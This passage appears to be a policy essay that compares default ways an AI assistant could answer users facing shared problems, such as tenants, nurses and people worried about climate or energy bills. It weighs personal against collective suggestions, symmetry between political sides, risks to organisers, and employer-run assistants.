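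The order's second principle mainly forbids what developers do intentionally. Like OpenAI's rule against steering, it doesn't clearly cover an unintended lean toward individual or collective action. Testers who look for unsolicited content examine the answers themselves, but they can only catch what a model adds. If a tester counted a line about tenants' associations as ideological, a cautious vendor would have reason to remove it, and the same test would not detect that it was missing.

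### Would you accept it from the other side?

You can test a proposed default by asking whether you would accept it if it helped the other side organise. For example, the rule might be that when a user describes a problem the neighbours probably share, the assistant suggests asking them about it. Someone who likes this rule for the tenant should also accept it for a homeowner upset about a planned block of flats. Likewise, an assistant that helps tenants find a tenants' association should help a landlord find a landlords' association, and one that tells the nurse how to raise staffing with her colleagues should tell a gun owner how to join others in opposing a new permit rule.

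The executive order does badly on this test in one respect. It forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), so its only example comes from the left. Its supporters can ask themselves whether they would accept the same order from a later president who had replaced "DEI" with "Christian nationalism". Critics of the current order who would welcome that one would be as inconsistent as supporters who would reject it. The Office of Management and Budget's version does better because it leaves out the example.

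The two cases must be alike in ways that matter. A nurse can lose her job for organising and a homeowner usually can't, so an assistant should warn the nurse about retaliation even if it doesn't warn the homeowner. Corrections don't have to be symmetrical either. If one campaign's leaflet contains a false statistic, the assistant should correct it without looking for one in the other side's leaflet.

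A rule can also treat groups equally and still have lopsided results. If the assistant encourages tenants and homeowners equally, but homeowners have more free evenings and a planning meeting to attend, the rule may do more to block housing than to protect tenants. People who care mainly about rents might then reject the rule, but they would have to argue openly that lower rents matter more than equal treatment.

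A rule of never mentioning collective action to anyone also passes the test, but it best suits people who don't need the suggestion, such as landlords who already belong to an association and homeowners who already go to meetings.

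## Possible defaults compared on the same requests

Even a rule of never mentioning collective action can pass the symmetry test, so developers need other criteria for choosing a default. The six defaults compared here range from answering the question exactly as worded to asking what the user wants before suggesting anything. Each has to work for the climate question, the exhausted nurse, the tenant and a fourth user, who writes "How can I cut my energy bill?" This user only wants a lower bill. They distrust unions and regulation but don't say so.

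### Staying within the question

An assistant that answers within the frame of the question would treat the nurse's workload as fixed, because she did:

> "Take a short walk or do ten minutes of slow breathing after each shift, and turn down the next extra shift if you can afford to. If you're still exhausted in two weeks, see your doctor."

This is short and leaves decisions about her own life to her. She may already have spent a year arguing about staffing. The same default gives the fourth user what they asked for.

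But the frame can be an accident of wording, as when people say "What can I do?" from habit. Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, the factual parts of an answer to an objective question weren't supposed to depend on how the question was phrased. Anthropic wants Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider the goal behind them. If a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. By analogy, Claude could mention that the nurse's colleagues may have the same problem without drafting a petition she didn't ask for.

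### Leaning one way

An assistant that leans personal would put solo measures first even when the user hasn't asked for them. The tenant might read:

> "Check that the notice is valid. Then offer to sign a two-year lease in return for a 6 percent rise, and look up three similar flats so you know what moving would cost."

The tenant can do all of this within a few days, at little risk and without relying on anyone. Personal measures also have better trial evidence for stress. But for the climate question, this default leaves out what may be the most important part of the answer.

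It could also weaken groups by encouraging people to leave them. In Cloverleaf's *LLM Research Report* (2026), which tested AI advice on workplace conflicts, 27 of 30 answers about conflicts with a manager raised quitting as a legitimate option. Raising an option isn't the same as recommending it. Cloverleaf also sells coaching software to employers, so it benefits from making general chatbots look bad for teams. Still, quitting is an individual solution. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organisation loses its most effective critics when the people who care most about quality can easily leave. If assistants made quitting easier for the most capable nurses, those who stayed might find it harder to get better staffing.

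The opposite default leans collective, to correct for decades of messages about personal responsibility. Its answer to the climate question might be:

> "The most useful thing you can do is join a local group campaigning for cleaner power, go to its next meeting, and write to your representative this week. Flying less helps too, but it won't change the rules."

Supporters of a default that favors collective action can point out that users already know about recycling, but few know which local groups meet or when. However, nobody has measured how far assistants lean now, so nobody knows how large a correction to make or when to stop.

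Specific political advice is also hard to distinguish from persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) scores chatbots on how strongly they urge users to act outside the chat, giving the top score of 5 to an answer like "Call your state rep this week; here's what to say" and a 3 to a soft suggestion to talk to others. The details that make a collective suggestion usable therefore also make it a stronger push. That's fine when the user wants to campaign, but this default pushes people who haven't said they do. OpenAI's 2025 rules include an example in which a user asks whether it's OK to celebrate Independence Day, and they fault a reply for its "heavy-handed emphasis on critical reflection and activism". The fourth user would probably find a paragraph about energy campaigns heavy-handed too.

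### Showing both kinds

An assistant could avoid leaning by listing both personal and collective options:

> "On your own, you can check that the notice is valid, offer a longer lease for a smaller rise, or look for a cheaper flat. With your neighbours, you can find out who else got an increase and reply to the landlord together. I'd check first whether your lease protects you if the landlord objects."

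The tenant learns that both routes exist and can choose between them. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), a guide to the footprint of computing, also gives both individual and collective tips for using AI responsibly. It presents them alongside the "inaction triangle", in which citizens blame companies, companies say they only meet customers' needs, and politicians say they follow citizens' wishes. Listing both kinds of action makes it harder for each group to shift responsibility to another.

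A list can still mislead, because items of the same length look equally worthwhile. It also doesn't show how the assistant chose them. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) contrasts chatbots with search engines, which typically show several sources side by side, and argues that chatbots often hide their choices about what to include. Including campaigns from all sides would make the list fairer but longer, and most of it would be clutter for the fourth user.

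### Ranking by effect

Another default ranks all the options by their likely effect on the user's stated aim, with sizes and uncertainty. The US Department of Energy estimates that turning a thermostat back by 7 to 10°F for eight hours a day can save up to 10 percent on heating and cooling. If these make up half of a $2,400 yearly bill, the fourth user might read:

> "Turning the thermostat back for eight hours a day could save you up to about $120 a year. Sealing draughts probably saves less, but it's cheap. If your supplier has asked for a price rise, you can send the regulator an objection, though one objection probably won't change your bill."

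This default puts the most weight on accuracy, and it doesn't require the assistant to guess anyone's politics. The personalised climate chatbot tested by Remshard and colleagues worked similarly. It also had instructions not to suggest things the user couldn't do, such as installing a heat pump in a rented home. The chatbot slightly improved how people ranked actions, but not their judgment of whether an action's effect was small, moderate or large. An assistant may therefore need to explain the size of each effect more plainly than a ranking does.

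Ranking by the user's own aim also brings back Olson's problem. Suppose the supplier has 500,000 customers, and one objection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lowering everyone's bill by $24 a year. The expected saving is 2.4 cents for the user but $12,000 for all the customers. The user asked about one bill, so the objection belongs at the bottom of the list. But if every customer's assistant puts it there, hardly anybody will object. The climate question is different because the user already wants a shared outcome, so the ranking should count benefits to everyone.

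### Asking first

The tenant's message contains no question, which makes it the best case for asking about the aim:

> "Do you want to stay in this flat, or are you open to moving? Do you know whether your neighbours got the same increase?"

A reply takes the tenant ten seconds and could save them from reading the wrong advice. The tenant also learns from the second question that the neighbours might be in the same position. This is useful to know, and the question therefore steers the tenant a little, as any choice of questions would.

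Questions can also annoy people. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that helps people decide how to vote, recommended probing questions to encourage reflection. But some participants liked features of the chatbot that others found irritating, so the study also recommended letting users choose how much it says. An exhausted nurse may not want to answer a series of questions before she gets any help. Anthropic says unnecessary clarifying questions make Claude annoying, at least in simple tasks it carries out for users. OpenAI's 2025 rules suggest a compromise in which the assistant usually attempts an answer and says what information would improve it. For the tenant, the assistant could write a sentence on checking the notice and then ask the two questions.

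### The six compared

| Default | Accuracy about what works | Fit with aim and urgency | Symmetry test | If millions receive it | Length and burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within the question | Sound but partial | Good for the nurse and the energy bill | Passes | Repeats users' own framing | Short |
| Lean personal | Good on stress, poor on climate | Good when help is urgent | Passes, but suits people who are already organised | More people act alone | Short |
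| Lean collective | Goes beyond the evidence | Poor for the nurse and the energy bill | Passes only if it also helps opponents organise | Gives the developer most political influence | Medium |
| List both kinds | Fair, but hides differences in size | Fair for most users | Passes if the options come from all sides | Neighbours hear of the same joint option | Long |
| Rank by effect | Best where good estimates exist | Good if the aim is clear | Passes if all estimates get equal scrutiny | One wrong estimate misleads everyone | Long |
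| Ask first | Depends on the later answer | Best for the tenant, poor in a crisis | Passes | Advice varies with users' aims | Short, but delays help |

The criteria deserve different weights in different conversations. Length hardly matters to somebody planning a year of climate volunteering, but it matters a great deal to the nurse after a night shift. A more basic fault of the two leaning defaults is that the developer chooses the emphasis before seeing the message, and nothing in the rule corrects it if it is wrong for the user.

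A default meant to respond to the situation may not do so in practice. Fortune (2026) describes a test in which seven models chose between two strategies for workplace dilemmas, such as whether to use technology to replace workers or to assist them. Across 15,000 simulations and scenarios, the models usually favoured the same strategy, whatever the details. An assistant told to rank options for each user could give nearly everyone the same ranking.

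The effect on millions of users could also be smaller than the size of the audience suggests. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real money after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ across the groups. But all the participants already knew they could donate. Telling a tenant about an option they had never considered might have more effect.

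Nobody knows how much crowding out an assistant's answers would cause, so it helps to compare how each default would fail if the effect were large and if it were small.

| Default | If crowding out is real | If crowding out is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the question | Some collective action is lost when users ask for personal tips | Users miss options they didn't ask about |
| Lean personal | The most collective action is lost | Users get useful tips but hear little about acting together |
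| Lean collective | Little is lost | Users give up practical help for no reason |
| List both kinds | The loss is probably small | Users read a longer answer |
| Rank by effect | The loss could be larger if only personal options have numbers | Users read a longer answer |
| Ask first | Depends on the later answer | Users spend time replying |

Favouring personal action is the worst default if personal action crowds out collective action. Even if it doesn't, an answer that never mentions the neighbours does nothing to help tenants find one another. Listing both kinds of action works tolerably well in either case. The climate megastudy supports this, since some messages that mixed the two increased advocacy.

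### Collective options without numbers

Ranking options is hardest when nobody knows how much a collective option achieves. Leaving that option out may lead users to think it matters less, and inventing a figure would be dishonest. An assistant can instead estimate the lowest chance of success that would make the option worth trying.

Suppose a joint letter could cut the increase on a $1,500 rent from 15 percent to 8, saving each tenant $1,260 a year. If signing and helping takes an evening the tenant values at $40, it is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success by about 3 percentage points. A 1 percent risk of losing the flat, at a cost of $5,000, raises that threshold to about 7 points. In the building of twelve households, one signature had about a 16 percent chance of being the eighth that the letter needed. Signing would therefore be worthwhile if the landlord had at least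 about a 45 percent chance of agreeing to the smaller increase after getting eight signatures. The tenant can probably judge that chance better than the assistant can.

The method works less well for the climate. If a campaign by 200 volunteers could prevent a million tonnes of emissions, and the group raised its chance of success by 0.034 percentage points, the average volunteer would do more good than by skipping a long flight. Almost any campaign could claim an effect that small, and the million tonnes may be a guess too. A large enough potential benefit can make even a very unlikely success look worth pursuing. The assistant should therefore show the assumptions and describe the result as a reason to look into the campaign, without ranking it above skipping the flight.

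OpenAI's 2025 rules also advise against expressing uncertainty in percentages unless the user asks for them. An answer like "I don't know how likely this is to work, but even a modest chance would make it worth spending an evening on" is probably enough for most tenants.

### Users for whom organising is dangerous

In 2018, workers at Jasic Technology, a manufacturer in Shenzhen, China, tried to form a union. Police detained about 30 workers and supporters. China allows unions within its official federation, and the workers said local federation officials had at first encouraged them. So an assistant that checked only whether unions were legal could have given them disastrous advice.

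A live-in carer whose visa depends on her employer, or a tenant without immigration papers, can be at serious risk from collective action even in a country with strong unions. Any default that has the assistant suggest collective options unprompted could harm such users, and leaning toward collective action would do so most often.

Silence has drawbacks too. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, refusing to discuss a polarising topic counts as pursuing an agenda, because it "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". An assistant that never mentions organising helps a government that arrests organisers. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant not to volunteer steps that could endanger a user living under such a government, but to answer truthfully if the user asks about them, including what has happened to people who tried. The same rules call for telling users about possible side effects of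 advice, which would include arrest.

When the assistant can't tell where the user is, it should ask, even though this delays the answer, because a wrong guess could get someone jailed. It should also be careful about asking for names or plans, since police who search a phone may find the conversation.

### Assistants run by an employer

*AI is now every employee's secret HR adviser* (Campbell, 2026) reports that New Zealand employees increasingly ask AI tools about their workplace rights before going to a manager or HR. Sometimes the employer provides the tool. A hospital whose wellbeing app discusses only sleep and relaxation has a financial interest in its nurses treating their workload as fixed.

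In its 2025 rules, OpenAI gave businesses wide freedom to customise its models, trusting that businesses with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". This reasoning is weak for the hospital's app because the hospital, not the nurses, chooses it. The nurses can open another assistant on their own phones, but only if they realise this one has left something out.

Anthropic tells Claude to follow restrictions that plausibly have a legitimate business reason, and limiting a wellbeing app to sleep and relaxation would probably qualify. But Claude should not follow instructions to deceive users or withhold information in ways that damage their interests. An instruction to tell nurses that they may not discuss staffing with one another would clearly fail this test, and would also be legally risky in many American workplaces. An instruction to answer every complaint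 about workload with a breathing exercise is harder to judge. Offering a nurse only the exercise could cost her thousands of dollars if she has mentioned unpaid overtime, but may cost her nothing if she has only said that she's tired.

Privacy matters as much as content. In *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, Illingworth (2026) describes how Microsoft's compliance software audits every exchange with its Copilot assistant and keeps copies that compliance staff can search. Illingworth knew of no proven case of an employer disciplining someone for what they typed into such a tool. American law forbids spying on employees to detect union organising, but Steffens told a House of Representatives committee that the penalty can be as light as posting a notice.

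Asking whether colleagues have the same problem is among the most helpful things an independent assistant can do for the nurse. In the hospital's app, the same question could put her colleagues' names in a record that her employer can search. A safer reply there would be:

> "I can help with sleep and stress here, but not with staffing. Your employer may be able to read this chat, so you may want to ask about staffing somewhere else."

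Anthropic's rules support the first sentence but don't clearly require the second.

Union Label, which campaigns for unions, alleges that bots spread misinformation about union dues and strikes. But a union that ran its own assistant would have an interest in recruiting members, so the assistant should disclose who runs it and mention what a worker can do without joining.

### Tools designed for groups

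No published proposal seems to specify how much of a general assistant's answer should cover collective options. Existing proposals mostly describe separate tools for people who already want to act together. Nesta's *Civic AI Toolkit* offers a blueprint for communities taking climate action. Dark Matter Labs' *CivicAI* describes a scenario in which residents and machines map and maintain a city's trees together. *GigSense* (2024) presents a tool to help gig workers pool what they know.

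Residents of Kirklees, a district in northern England, have tried one such tool. Small groups used AI assistants with local knowledge to discuss options for climate action. Council climate officers and a researcher then rated the groups' policy suggestions without knowing which group had written them. The *Report for Kirklees Council* (2026) found that the assistants improved the suggestions' quality by about 37 percent on average. It also warned that the assistants could interrupt the discussion and leave people less confident, and that the groups still needed human facilitators.

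These residents had already agreed to meet, so the trial doesn't show whether an assistant can bring people together. It does suggest that, after the tenant has spoken to the neighbours, a general assistant could also help all twelve households compare their options in one shared conversation.
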